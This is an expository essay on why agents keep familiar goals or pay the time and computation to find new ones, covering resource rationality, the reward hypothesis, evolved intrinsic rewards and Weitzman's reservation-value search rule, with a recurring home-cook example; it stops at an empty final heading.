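# Choosing goals with limited time and computation: keeping familiar goals or paying to find better ones

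## What choosing a goal involves and what it costs

Goal selection is how an agent decides which future outcome to work toward. Psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how people and machines reach goals that someone has already set. They have studied much less where those goals come from, although people choose their own all the time and some artificial agents now do too. To choose a goal, an agent has to think of a possible one, judge whether it would be worth reaching and work out how to reach it. This takes time and computation that it could have used for something else. An agent can often use less of both by returning to a goal that has worked before.

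A home cook with one free evening a week has mastered a mushroom risotto. It comes out well, the guests like it and the shopping takes ten minutes. There may be a better project, such as hand-pulled noodles or a dish the cook has never heard of. But looking for it would take up part of the evening, and the cook might find nothing better.

### What a goal is

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly define goals as "mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour", and distinguish them from the actions that serve them and from their utility. The cook's goal is a good risotto on the table tonight, and stirring the rice is an action. If the nearest shop has run out of the right rice, the cook might drive across town for it, which changes the actions but not the goal.

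A preference is also less than a goal, because it only ranks outcomes, whereas a goal is an outcome that the agent has adopted. The cook may prefer noodles to risotto for years without ever setting out to make them. Researchers can see the difference in behaviour by offering people the same options before and after they pick a goal. Holton and colleagues report that picking a goal makes people more likely to choose whatever fits it, a shift that a ranking alone would not produce.

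Acting from habit doesn't require imagining the future. A cook who salts the pot at the same moment every week, even when the stock is already salty, is responding to the situation without an outcome in mind.

Reward is harder to separate from a goal, because two literatures define the terms in opposite orders. In the computational tradition, as Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe it in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, and the goal is whatever objective the agent optimises. Rewards come first, and goals serve them. Molinaro and Collins themselves define reward as a signal of how well the agent is doing with respect to its current goal, so nothing counts as a reward until the agent has a goal. A good deal of the disagreement about goal choice depends on which definition is used.

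### Selecting a goal and pursuing it

Goal selection is choosing which goal to adopt, and goal pursuit is the planning and acting that follow. A cook who decides at breakfast to make risotto has selected a goal but hardly begun to pursue it. A family of theories called "Rubicon models" (after the river whose crossing committed Caesar to civil war) treats the two as separate phases. In these models, a person weighs possible goals and commits to one, then stops weighing the others and works toward it.

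The two phases may also involve different kinds of thinking. Holton and colleagues describe an experiment by Cushman and Morris in which participants tended to select a goal by habit, based on what had worked before, and then planned flexibly to reach it. Many cooks similarly choose a cookbook they trust out of habit, then plan the shopping carefully.

Why study selection by itself? Molinaro and Collins make the case through reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its vocabulary is small:

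- A state is the agent's situation as the agent represents it: rice half cooked, guests due in twenty minutes.
- An action is something the agent can do to change the state, such as adding stock.
- A policy is a rule that pairs each state with an action.
- A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome, and a learning agent tries to accumulate those numbers.
- Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. In symbols, V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E stands for the expected amount, each r is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the distant ones.

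Chopped onions bring no reward in themselves, but the state of having chopped them has value, since dinner is nearer.

Molinaro and Collins argue that states, actions and rewards all depend on the goal, though models of learning mostly treat them as fixed. They give the example of two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom course. The skiers attend to different things, consider different movements and find different outcomes satisfying. Several findings support this. Monkeys that had learned to judge either the colour or the motion of dots showed different activity in the prefrontal cortex for the same dots, depending on which they had to judge. When people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, their choices and brain responses reflected an object's usefulness for that purpose more than its identity. The same grasping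 movement is accompanied by different activity in a brain region that represents movement, depending on whether the aim is to eat the object or put it somewhere. Marathon runners' satisfaction with a finishing time depends on the time they were aiming for.

If goals affect learning that much, a theory that takes them as given seems to leave one of its inputs unexplained. But in most of these experiments the experimenter supplied the goal, so the results show how much a goal affects learning once someone has it and provide little evidence about how that person would have chosen one.

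Molinaro and Collins propose treating goal selection like any other decision, in which the agent assigns values to possible goals and follows some policy for picking among them. They warn that this choice is usually internal and can't be observed, and that the theory is somewhat circular, since goals determine what is rewarding and past rewards determine which goals look valuable. They think this circularity may be a real feature of minds and could help explain how interests deepen and addictions take hold. It also makes an agent's observed preference for a goal weak evidence about why the agent first chose it.

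### Why planning is expensive

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as mentally simulating where different courses of action would lead and taking the one with the highest expected value. This gets harder quickly as steps are added, because an agent with K options at each of N steps has Kᴺ sequences to compare. If making hand-pulled noodles involves ten decisions (such as which flour to use, how much water to add and how long to rest the dough) with four options each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to make them. Two more such decisions bring the number to nearly 17 million.

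Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain-imaging evidence of a slow, step-by-step kind of mental simulation that takes roughly 800 milliseconds per state. The tree of possibilities for the noodles holds about 1.4 million states, so a cook who visited each one once at that pace would need about thirteen days. Brains also replay sequences with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, but even at that speed the search would take more than fifteen hours. These times are for a single goal, and comparing several goals in the same way would mean repeating the search for each.

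In practice, people abandon unpromising branches early and look only a few steps ahead. They can also skip the simulation and go by how similar choices turned out before, a method researchers call model-free. It is fast but requires past experience. The cook has made risotto many times and can rely on memory, but has little or no experience with noodles and so must simulate the options slowly or guess.

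### Trying things out, and paying to think

A gambler choosing between two slot machines faces a simpler version of the cook's choice. Suppose one machine pays $6 on every pull. A new machine pays either $10 every time or nothing every time, with equal odds, and the player can't tell which without pulling it. The new machine is worth $5 a pull on average, so a player with one pull left should stay with the old one. With two pulls left, staying earns $12, but trying the new machine earns an average of $13. The player gets $20 if it is the good one and $6 if it is the bad one, because they can go back to the old machine for the last pull. Using the best option known so far is called exploitation, and trying an option to learn about it is called exploration. Exploration can be the better choice even when the option looks worse on average, if enough uses remain to benefit from what is learned.

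The gambler's only expense is the pull. For the cook, thinking costs something too, and a theory called resource rationality puts that cost into the definition of a good choice. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The older standard, against which Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, set their approach, asks a rational agent to maximise expected utility and makes no allowance for the effort of working out how. A resource-rational agent thinks further only while

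expected improvement in the choice − cost of the extra thinking > 0.

Suppose the risotto rates 7 out of 10 as an evening's project. An hour with the cookbooks has a one-in-four chance of finding a dish that rates 9, and if the search fails, the cook makes the risotto. The expected improvement is a quarter of 2 points, or 0.5. If the cook values the lost hour at 1 point, the search is a mistake, even though the cookbooks may well contain a better dish. If a friend narrows the options so that the search takes ten minutes, the lost time is worth only about 0.17 points, and the search becomes worthwhile.

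It would be odd, then, to call the cook who skips the hour-long search irrational or lazy. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of young children, who cannot run a mile in under four minutes. That is a fact about them, but saying that they are not excellent runners applies a standard of excellence, which someone could dispute. Resource rationality adjusts the standard to fit the facts about what a mind can do and how fast. The danger is that almost any choice will look optimal under some assumption about how much time or effort thinking takes. The account explains a choice only where a researcher can measure or change that time or effort without inferring it from the choice itself.

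### Three problems in choosing a goal

The slot machine example leaves out most of what makes goals hard to choose. Both machines are in plain view, they pay in money, and anyone can pull a lever. A cook looking for a project has to think of options, judge how valuable they are, and work out which ones are achievable. The preprint *Understanding goal selection through human limitations* calls these problems consideration, evaluation and feasibility. It observes that human goal selection is flexible yet structured, which existing accounts explain by a biological reward function that may have been adaptive over evolutionary time. The preprint argues that these accounts struggle to explain how quickly people re-evaluate goals when circumstances change. It offers a resource-rational account "without appealing to intrinsic rewards", which are rewards the agent generates internally, for example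 for novelty or progress.

Consideration concerns which goals come to mind. Thousands of dishes exist, but the cook will compare perhaps four, which make up the consideration set. The cook won't choose a dish outside this set, however good it is. The risotto comes to mind without effort, so it is in the set.

The cook must then evaluate the candidates, estimating, for example, how much these guests would enjoy hand-pulled noodles and how much the cook would enjoy making them. Having never made them, the cook can reason from similar dishes or copy someone else. Molinaro and Collins point out that watching other people pursue a goal gives a rough idea of how appealing it is, what it requires and how likely it is to succeed, so the observer doesn't have to work these out. The cook has better evidence about the risotto, from memories of making it on many evenings.

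Feasibility is how likely the agent is to reach the goal, and how many steps or how much effort it would take. The multiplying sequences of steps make this hard to judge for an unfamiliar dish like the noodles, because the cook needs at least a rough plan for making them. The cook already has a plan that works for the risotto. The problems need not arise in a fixed order. For example, a cook with a broken oven can rule out a soufflé before considering whether anybody would like one.

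A familiar goal is one for which the agent already has a value estimate, a test of success and a workable plan or skill. A novel goal lacks at least one of these, and its discovery cost is the time, effort and computation it takes to think of the goal, judge its worth and find out how to reach it. Novelty comes in degrees. The cook may know exactly how good a bowl of ramen can be but not how to make the broth. With the noodles, the test of success might be missing, if the cook cannot tell by touch when the dough is ready to pull.

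Keeping a familiar goal saves only the discovery cost. The risotto still takes the cook an hour at the stove every time, and the value the cook remembers can go out of date as the guests tire of it.

### How much the costs explain

Molinaro and Collins cite studies in which people often reuse and recombine goals they have pursued before, and tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded. The time and computation needed to find new goals would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler cause, preference. A cook might make risotto every week because it is their favorite dish. Theories that explain goals by reward can therefore account for the repetition without assuming that thinking takes time or computation.

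To find out why the cook keeps making risotto, we could remove the effort of switching to noodles. Watching the cook for a year would not settle the question. We could give the cook a reliable noodle recipe, the ingredients, a lesson in pulling the dough and a truthful report that the guests prefer noodles. If the cook then switches, the effort of discovering a better goal was the obstacle. If the cook still makes risotto, the reason must be a liking for the dish itself or an attachment to the goal. Most real choices probably mix these causes. The effort of thinking also cannot by itself make one dinner better than another, so the cook's values of 7 and 9 need a separate explanation. How much of goal choice does the effort of finding, judging and planning explain, and how much depends on whatever determines those values?

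## Explaining goals by reward and by evolution

The cook values the risotto at 7 and a better dish at 9, and these values need an explanation. The standard explanation in the study of learning is that a goal is worth as much as the reward the agent expects from pursuing it. A related explanation starts earlier, with the evolution of whatever makes some outcomes rewarding.

### Goals as the pursuit of reward

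The argument from reward has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that has goals prefers some courses of events to others.
2. If these preferences are consistent enough, a reward function exists that matches them, so that the agent always prefers whatever brings more expected total reward.
3. Agents learn from experience which states lead to reward, and they adopt the goals from which they expect the most of it.
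4. Therefore an agent's reward function, along with what the agent has learned, explains which goals it chooses.

The second premise is a cautious form of the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. Sutton's version is unconditional and equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

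The hypothesis is attractive because it assumes little. A chess program can learn from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It doesn't have to be told to go after the queen, because positions with an extra queen lead to more wins and so acquire a high value. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) says that researchers commonly treat highly rewarding states as final goals and high-value states as subgoals.

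### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does up to some point. Since agents can rarely be sure how things will turn out, the ranking also has to include gambles between histories. Take an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. Its ranking must meet five conditions:

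- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, even if it finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: it also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: it prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to it as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so the event can weaken the preference but never reverse it.

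The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. An agent that meets them has a utility function u, which gives each history a number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A reward function of a sort follows at once, because each event can earn a reward equal to the change in utility it brings. But this reward depends on the agent's entire past, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth condition removes the problem. Bowling and colleagues proved that an agent meets all five if and only if its utility has the form

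u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t is an event, such as buying the rice, h is whatever follows, and t·h is t followed by h. The reward r(t) depends only on the latest event. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and most work on reinforcement learning assumes rewards of this kind.

Some human goals seem to violate the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that an agent cannot compare or measure on a common scale. For example, a person may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not consider them equally good.

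A firm limit on spending can also violate continuity. Suppose the cook wants the best dinner whose expected cost is at most $20. The cook prefers noodles at $20 to soup at $10, and ranks lobster at $30 last because it exceeds the budget. Continuity requires some gamble between noodles and lobster to be exactly as good as the soup. But any chance of lobster pushes the expected cost above $20, which makes the gamble worse than the soup. With no chance of lobster, the cook gets the noodles, which are better than the soup. Bowling and colleagues give a similar, more abstract example.

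Psychologists have also shown many times that people's choices violate the axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is distinct from the behaviour involved in pursuing it, so a person could have perfectly consistent goals and pursue them badly. This reply defends the argument's second premise, but it weakens the link between the reward function and people's behaviour, and the third premise depends on that link.

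### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose the same guests are coming on Friday and Saturday, and the cook wants only to avoid serving them the same dish twice. A Markov reward function that depends only on the day and the dish assigns four numbers: a for risotto on Friday, b for noodles on Friday, c for risotto on Saturday and d for noodles on Saturday. The two acceptable plans earn a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting Saturday's rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

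This is a household version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which an agent must take a different action in each of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in one direction, which can be any of the four. To see how common such tasks are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no matching reward function, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

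The cook can get around the problem by remembering what the guests ate on Friday. If Saturday's state includes that meal, the reward function can give noodles a high number after risotto and a low one after noodles. In the terms of Bowling and colleagues, the original preference broke the fifth condition because Friday's dinner reversed the ranking of Saturday's dishes. The example shows that a reward function needs enough information, but not that people want things no reward could represent.

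All this tells us less than it may seem to about how agents choose goals. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. They separate what Alice wants from how she can convey it to Bob, and suggest that reward may be best seen as a way of conveying it. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also starts with preferences and builds a reward function to fit them. Someone who knew all of the cook's preferences could write down such a function without learning why the cook has them, or whether anything in the cook's brain computes the function. Similarly, the fact that no Markov reward can express a particular task is not evidence that people choose goals by some other method. The explanation therefore depends on its third premise, which is a claim about how agents work and needs evidence from their behaviour. The explanation would also be circular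 if an animal's reward function depends on its current goal, as Amir and colleagues argue.

### Where the reward function comes from

A researcher who trains a program writes its reward function by hand, but nobody does this for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call the difficulty the "reward paradox". The world supplies an animal with tastes, sights and warmth, none of them labelled as a reward, so the animal has to work out for itself how good each one is. A common solution is to suppose that evolution shaped the reward function:

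1. What an animal learns during its life depends on what it finds rewarding from the start.
2. Animals inherit what they find rewarding, with some variation.
3. Evolution favours the reward functions that lead animals to learn behaviour that leaves more descendants.
4. An animal with a short life, poor senses or little foresight leaves more descendants if it finds eating, exploring and playing rewarding in themselves than if only reproduction rewards it.
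5. Therefore animals, including people, have inherited intrinsic rewards for such activities, and they choose goals that promise those rewards.

Evidence from psychology supports the conclusion, at least the part that intrinsic rewards are inherited. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews experiments in which monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward, and pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats endured shocks from an electrified grid to reach new places. The animals' liking for exploring persisted without food. If they had learned it because exploring led to food, it should have faded when the food stopped coming, as learned rewards do. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to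 learn that exploring brings rewards.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the evolutionary argument into a search problem. Take one kind of learner and a set R of candidate reward functions. Give the learner a candidate r, and let it live out many lifetimes in environments drawn at random from some range. The optimal reward function is the candidate whose learner is fittest on average:

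r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R.

Here h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime (for example, the number of offspring), and E is the average over environments and lifetimes. "Arg max" means the r for which this average is highest. The definition involves two nested searches. Evolution or a designer searches for a good reward function, and within that search each learner uses the reward function it has to find good behaviour. The learner maximises reward and never deals with fitness directly.

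The set R always includes a function that rewards fitness itself, so the optimal function can never do worse than that one. The simulations show that it can do better, even though fitness is what the search is meant to increase.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

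Each candidate reward function adds together two terms with different weights. One term is a reward for eating. The other equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action from 2 steps ago earns 0.5 and one from 20 steps ago earns 0.95, so this term rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done lately. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 randomly generated environments:

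| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on not-recent actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for fitness did far worse than one that wandered at random, because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck there. The best reward function put most of its weight on something with no fitness value in itself, which led the bird to visit all three corridors in turn. The bird still needed a small reward for eating, or it would have walked past the worms.

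The bird's poor memory explains the result. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the same bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. The second bird needed no extra reward and ate about 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate about 0.075 with the best reward function and almost none when rewarded only for eating.

They also varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. In this version the bird could see the worm, and the longest trip to a worm required looking 8 steps ahead. With no planning at all, the bird moved at random and no reward function could help it. With 8 or more steps, a reward for eating was already the best possible. In between, the extra reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from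 rewards that differ from its designer's goals.

The evolutionary explanation therefore already relies on cognitive limits, so it is wrong to present it as the alternative to an account based on limits. The two accounts differ over when the limits have their effect. According to Sorg and colleagues, limits determine which reward function a designer should build in, and the designer can be evolution. In a resource-rational account, the agent considers the time and computation that thinking takes when it chooses.

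Intrinsic rewards of this kind can also lead an agent to pursue goals that have no immediate use. Singh and colleagues built a second world in which an agent could open two boxes, but the boxes held no food during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than in other states (−0.05). The agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it knew how to find and open them.

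These simulations show what a good reward function would look like, but not that evolution would produce it. The researchers chose the ingredients, including the term for actions not taken recently, because they expected them to help, and a computer tried out the combinations. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to the real process by letting reward functions evolve as simulated animals are born and die. Smaller rewards for movement evolved when food was scarcer or when it moved from time to time. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, which suggests that selection constrains rewards less when they matter less.

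### The objection from rapid revaluation

*Understanding goal selection through human limitations* argues against biological reward functions on the grounds that evolution takes many generations, while people can change their minds about a goal in seconds. A hamburger that appeals to someone before lunch may not appeal afterwards. Juechems and Summerfield add that it may also be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian.

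The objection is mistaken because a reward function that changes slowly can still have an output that changes quickly. A thermostat's rule stays the same for years, yet the heating goes on and off all day because the temperature changes. An evolved reward function can likewise take the state of the body as an input. In the simulation that Singh and colleagues reported in 2009, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but could not eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 reward functions, the best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Drinking did not itself add fitness, yet thirst was penalised by every function that did better than rewarding fitness alone. The best function made drinking worthwhile only when the agent was thirsty, although the function never changed during the agent's life.

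A theory of drives that Juechems and Summerfield develop makes this more precise. The animal has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of its needs, and reward is the amount by which an event brings it closer to all of them together:

reward = distance to the setpoints before − distance to the setpoints after.

Suppose an animal is 2 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from having enough of both is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, and its reward is the reduction in that distance. A unit of food cuts the distance to 4.12, a reward of 0.35, while a unit of water cuts it to 3.61, a reward of 0.87, so the animal should drink. After 3 units of water, it is still 2 short of food but only 1 short of water. Now a unit of food gives a reward of 0.82 and a unit of water gives 0.24. The animal's preference has reversed within minutes, although the rule for calculating reward has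 stayed the same. This fits experiments in which animals approached food faster or slower as soon as their hunger changed, whatever their earlier training.

Evolution can explain hunger and thirst more easily than a vegetarian's refusal of a hamburger, because hunger and thirst mattered to our ancestors too. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people acquire new setpoints during their lives, for things such as moral worth or financial stability, and eating a hamburger might take a vegetarian further from one of them. But those setpoints are learned, so evolution can explain at most the capacity to acquire them. Alternatively, evolution may have supplied inputs general enough to apply to any activity. One candidate is learning progress, which Molinaro, Colas and colleagues study as a signal for choosing goals.

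Many sudden changes in a goal's appeal require only new information, not a new reward function or bodily state. If the cook hears that a guest is allergic to mushrooms, the risotto loses its appeal at once. The cook still wants the guests to be well and happy, but now expects the risotto to make one of them ill. In reinforcement learning terms, the goal's value has changed but the reward function has stayed the same. An agent that plans by simulating outcomes will revalue its goals this way whenever it learns something relevant.

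Speed alone, then, does not count against an evolved reward function. But if someone can add any input to the function after seeing what people do, it can fit every possible choice and explains nothing. Inputs also use memory and computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a billion ways, whereas the reward functions in the thirst simulation distinguished only four states. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for doubting that an agent could learn from rewards that depend on its whole history. A reward function that covered every context in advance would need the kind of capacity that people are assumed to lack, so the preprint's argument may still be partly right, though because of complexity rather than speed.

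### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The most useful cases are those in which an agent's limits change within its lifetime. Sorg and colleagues could search for a new reward function each time they gave the bird more foresight, but a person who gets a map or a reliable recipe keeps the reward function they were born with. Inherited rewards should therefore keep producing behaviour that suited the old limits, whereas an agent that considers the time and computation thinking takes as it chooses should adjust.

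Researchers could test this by having people play the bird's game. Under both accounts, players should visit the corridors in turn when the worm is hidden. When the worm is visible and the route to it is obvious, players have nothing left to find out. A player who still gives up worms to detour into corridors they haven't visited lately would seem to find the visits rewarding in themselves. A player who goes straight to the worm was probably exploring only for information. For a fair test, defenders of the evolutionary account would have to specify the inputs beforehand. Otherwise, they could accommodate either result by later deciding that the inherited reward applies only when the player is uncertain.

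An evolved reward function could also include a penalty for mental effort. If that penalty always matched what people actually give up by thinking, the two accounts would predict the same choices. Their predictions would differ when people give up unusually little or unusually much. For example, an experimenter could pay people enough to make up for the time they spend planning an unfamiliar project, and leave the rewards for finishing each project unchanged. If people still avoided the planning, and a preference for their old projects didn't explain why, an inherited dislike of effort would be the better explanation.

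## When a new goal is worth looking for

People who take into account the time and effort of thinking should look for a new goal only when the search is likely to be worth it. Economists have a rule for such decisions, which depends on quantities that researchers can vary, such as how much time or effort the search takes and how many times a person can use what they find. Researchers can therefore also use the rule to predict how people behave.

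### From slot machines to goals

The standard mathematical model of exploration is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. An agent has a fixed set of machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. In each round it pulls one lever and sees what that machine pays. It tries to maximize its total payout over all the rounds. The gambler choosing between a $6 machine and an untried one had a bandit problem with two machines.

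Goals differ from levers in ways that affect whether a new goal is worth looking for. The cook has no list of possible dishes, and must spend time and thought on a new dish before knowing whether it is a good idea. But the cook does this only once and can then use the recipe every week. The gambler can also go back to a good machine, but in the bandit problem the gambler doesn't have to spend separate time and thought finding out what a machine is like before playing it.

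### The reservation value

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem that does include such a fee. An agent he calls Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She knows each box's opening fee and how likely its possible rewards are. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps only the best reward she has found. She also has a fallback reward, which she can collect without opening any box. The fallback is like a familiar goal, and the closed boxes are like novel ones.

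Suppose there is one box left. Let y be the best reward Pandora has so far, X the unknown reward in the box and c the cost of opening it. If she stops, she gets y. If she opens the box, she pays c and takes whichever is larger, X or y. She gains X − y when the box holds something better and nothing when it doesn't, so she should open it if

E[max(X − y, 0)] > c.

The left side is the average gain. It shrinks as y grows, because a better fallback is harder to beat. At one particular value of y the gain exactly equals the cost. Weitzman calls this value the box's reservation price, z:

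E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Pandora should open the box if z is higher than what she already has, and otherwise keep what she has.

Suppose the cook now rates dinners from 0 to 20 and gives the risotto a 10. An unfamiliar dish is equally likely to rate anywhere from 0 to 20. Finding a recipe, planning it and judging how good the dinner would be takes effort worth 3 points. Half of all new dishes would beat the risotto, by 5 points on average, so the expected gain for one dinner is 2.5 points. This is less than the 3 points of effort, so the cook should make the risotto. For a fallback of value y, the expected gain is (20 − y)²/40, which equals 3 when y is about 9.05. This is the reservation value, and the risotto's 10 is just above it.

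### Using a goal more than once

Pandora collects her reward once, but Weitzman notes that a reward can stand for a stream of benefits. For a job seeker, it is the present value of all the future wages from a job, and the fallback is the present value of staying in the current one. Goals can be treated in the same way. If the cook will make the chosen dish n times, the gain comes n times but the cost of finding it comes only once, so looking is worthwhile when

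n × E[max(X − y, 0)] > c.

With two dinners ahead, the expected gain is 5, which is enough to justify the search. If half of all new dishes can't be made, perhaps because they need an oven the cook doesn't have, the cook discovers this during the search and goes back to the risotto. The expected gain per dinner then falls to 1.25. Two dinners give a total of only 2.5, which is too little to justify the search, so the cook needs at least three dinners ahead, for a total of 3.75.

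The reservation value per dinner rises with the number of uses. The cook should look whenever it is above 10:

| Number of uses | Reservation value if every new dish is feasible | Reservation value if half are feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.05 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 9.05 |
| 3 | 13.68 | 11.06 |
| 10 | 16.54 | 15.10 |

A cook with ten dinners ahead should therefore keep looking even if they already have a dish rated 15. Looking is much less attractive when only a few dinners remain and the cook already knows a good dish. If the risotto were rated 15, a search would gain only 0.625 points per dinner on average, and it would take five dinners to make up for the search.

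Distant uses may also count for less than near ones. If each dinner counts half as much as the one before and half of new dishes are infeasible, the gains add up to 1.25 + 0.625 + 0.3125 and so on, which never exceeds 2.5, so the search loses more than it gains however many dinners lie ahead. The loss can also be larger than it looks. If searching takes up the cook's whole free evening, the cook also misses a risotto worth 10, bringing the total loss to 13 points. Even if every new dish is feasible, it takes six later dinners to make up that loss.

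*"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (Attouch and Soubeyran, 2009) makes a similar comparison for an agent that has already found something better. The agent multiplies the improvement per unit of time by how long it expects to benefit, and moves only if the result is large enough relative to what it must sacrifice to move. If the cook has found a dish rated 12 but needs 3 points' worth of new equipment and practice, changing is worthwhile if the cook will make the dish twice, but not if only once. Attouch and Soubeyran show that an agent following such a rule can settle permanently into a routine that is not the best available, even among nearby options, because no improvement within reach justifies the sacrifice.

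### Which possibility to look into first

When there are several boxes, Weitzman proved that Pandora should open the one with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and stop once she holds a reward better than the reservation price of every closed box. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so with ten possible projects the cook needs to work out ten numbers and doesn't have to compare the 3,628,800 orders in which to investigate them.

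It can be best to start with an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company considers two technologies for making the same product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 per cent a period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth only 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because it can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails. This plan is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from the best plan that starts with alpha.

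The search order depends on the chance of finding something good enough to end the search. The severity of bad outcomes doesn't affect the order, because Pandora can reject them. For the same reason, uncertainty makes searching more attractive. If new dishes ranged only from 5 to 15, their average would still be 10, but the expected gain over the risotto would be 1.25 instead of 2.5.

If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Likewise, a cook with time to investigate only one project should prefer one that will probably turn out well. A cook who can investigate several might start with one that is unlikely to work but would be spectacular if it did.

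### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that inspection reveals X. In practice, a recipe that looks like a 15 may turn out to be an 8. The less the cook learns from inspecting a dish, the smaller the expected gain. If inspection revealed nothing, the cook would gain nothing from it, because the average new dish is no better than the risotto.

The familiar goal must also stay available. If looking for a new dish meant giving up the risotto for good, the cook would lose 3 points to exchange a certain 10 for an average of 10, and would not make up the loss over any number of dinners. People often keep their fallback while they look. An employee can apply for other jobs without resigning, and the cook can keep making risotto while reading about noodles. Weitzman warns that his rule can fail in extreme cases if the searcher collects rewards during the search, because it may be best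 to start with a cheap, low-risk project that brings in something while the search continues.

The economist Doval points out another assumption, that Pandora cannot take a box without opening it first. This assumption keeps the rule simple but limits where it applies. Suppose the cook could make an unfamiliar dish tonight without preparation and find out how good it is by eating it. This would bring an average of 10 points tonight and 12.5 at the next dinner, when the cook could choose the better dish. The total of 22.5 is more than the 22 from inspecting first or the 20 from making risotto twice. Discovery costs matter most for goals that an agent can't simply try, or that often fail. If half of new dishes were infeasible and the cook discovered this only at the table, trying one without inspecting it first would bring an average total of 16.25.

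Pandora also knows in advance which boxes exist, how their rewards are distributed, and that opening one reveals nothing about the others. A person looking for a goal may know none of this. Not knowing the distribution is the least serious problem. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for many searchers who learn about the distribution as they go. But a cook who finds noodles too difficult has probably also learned something about dumplings, and Weitzman thought the best strategy could become very complicated when one box provides information about another.

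### Looking for something good enough

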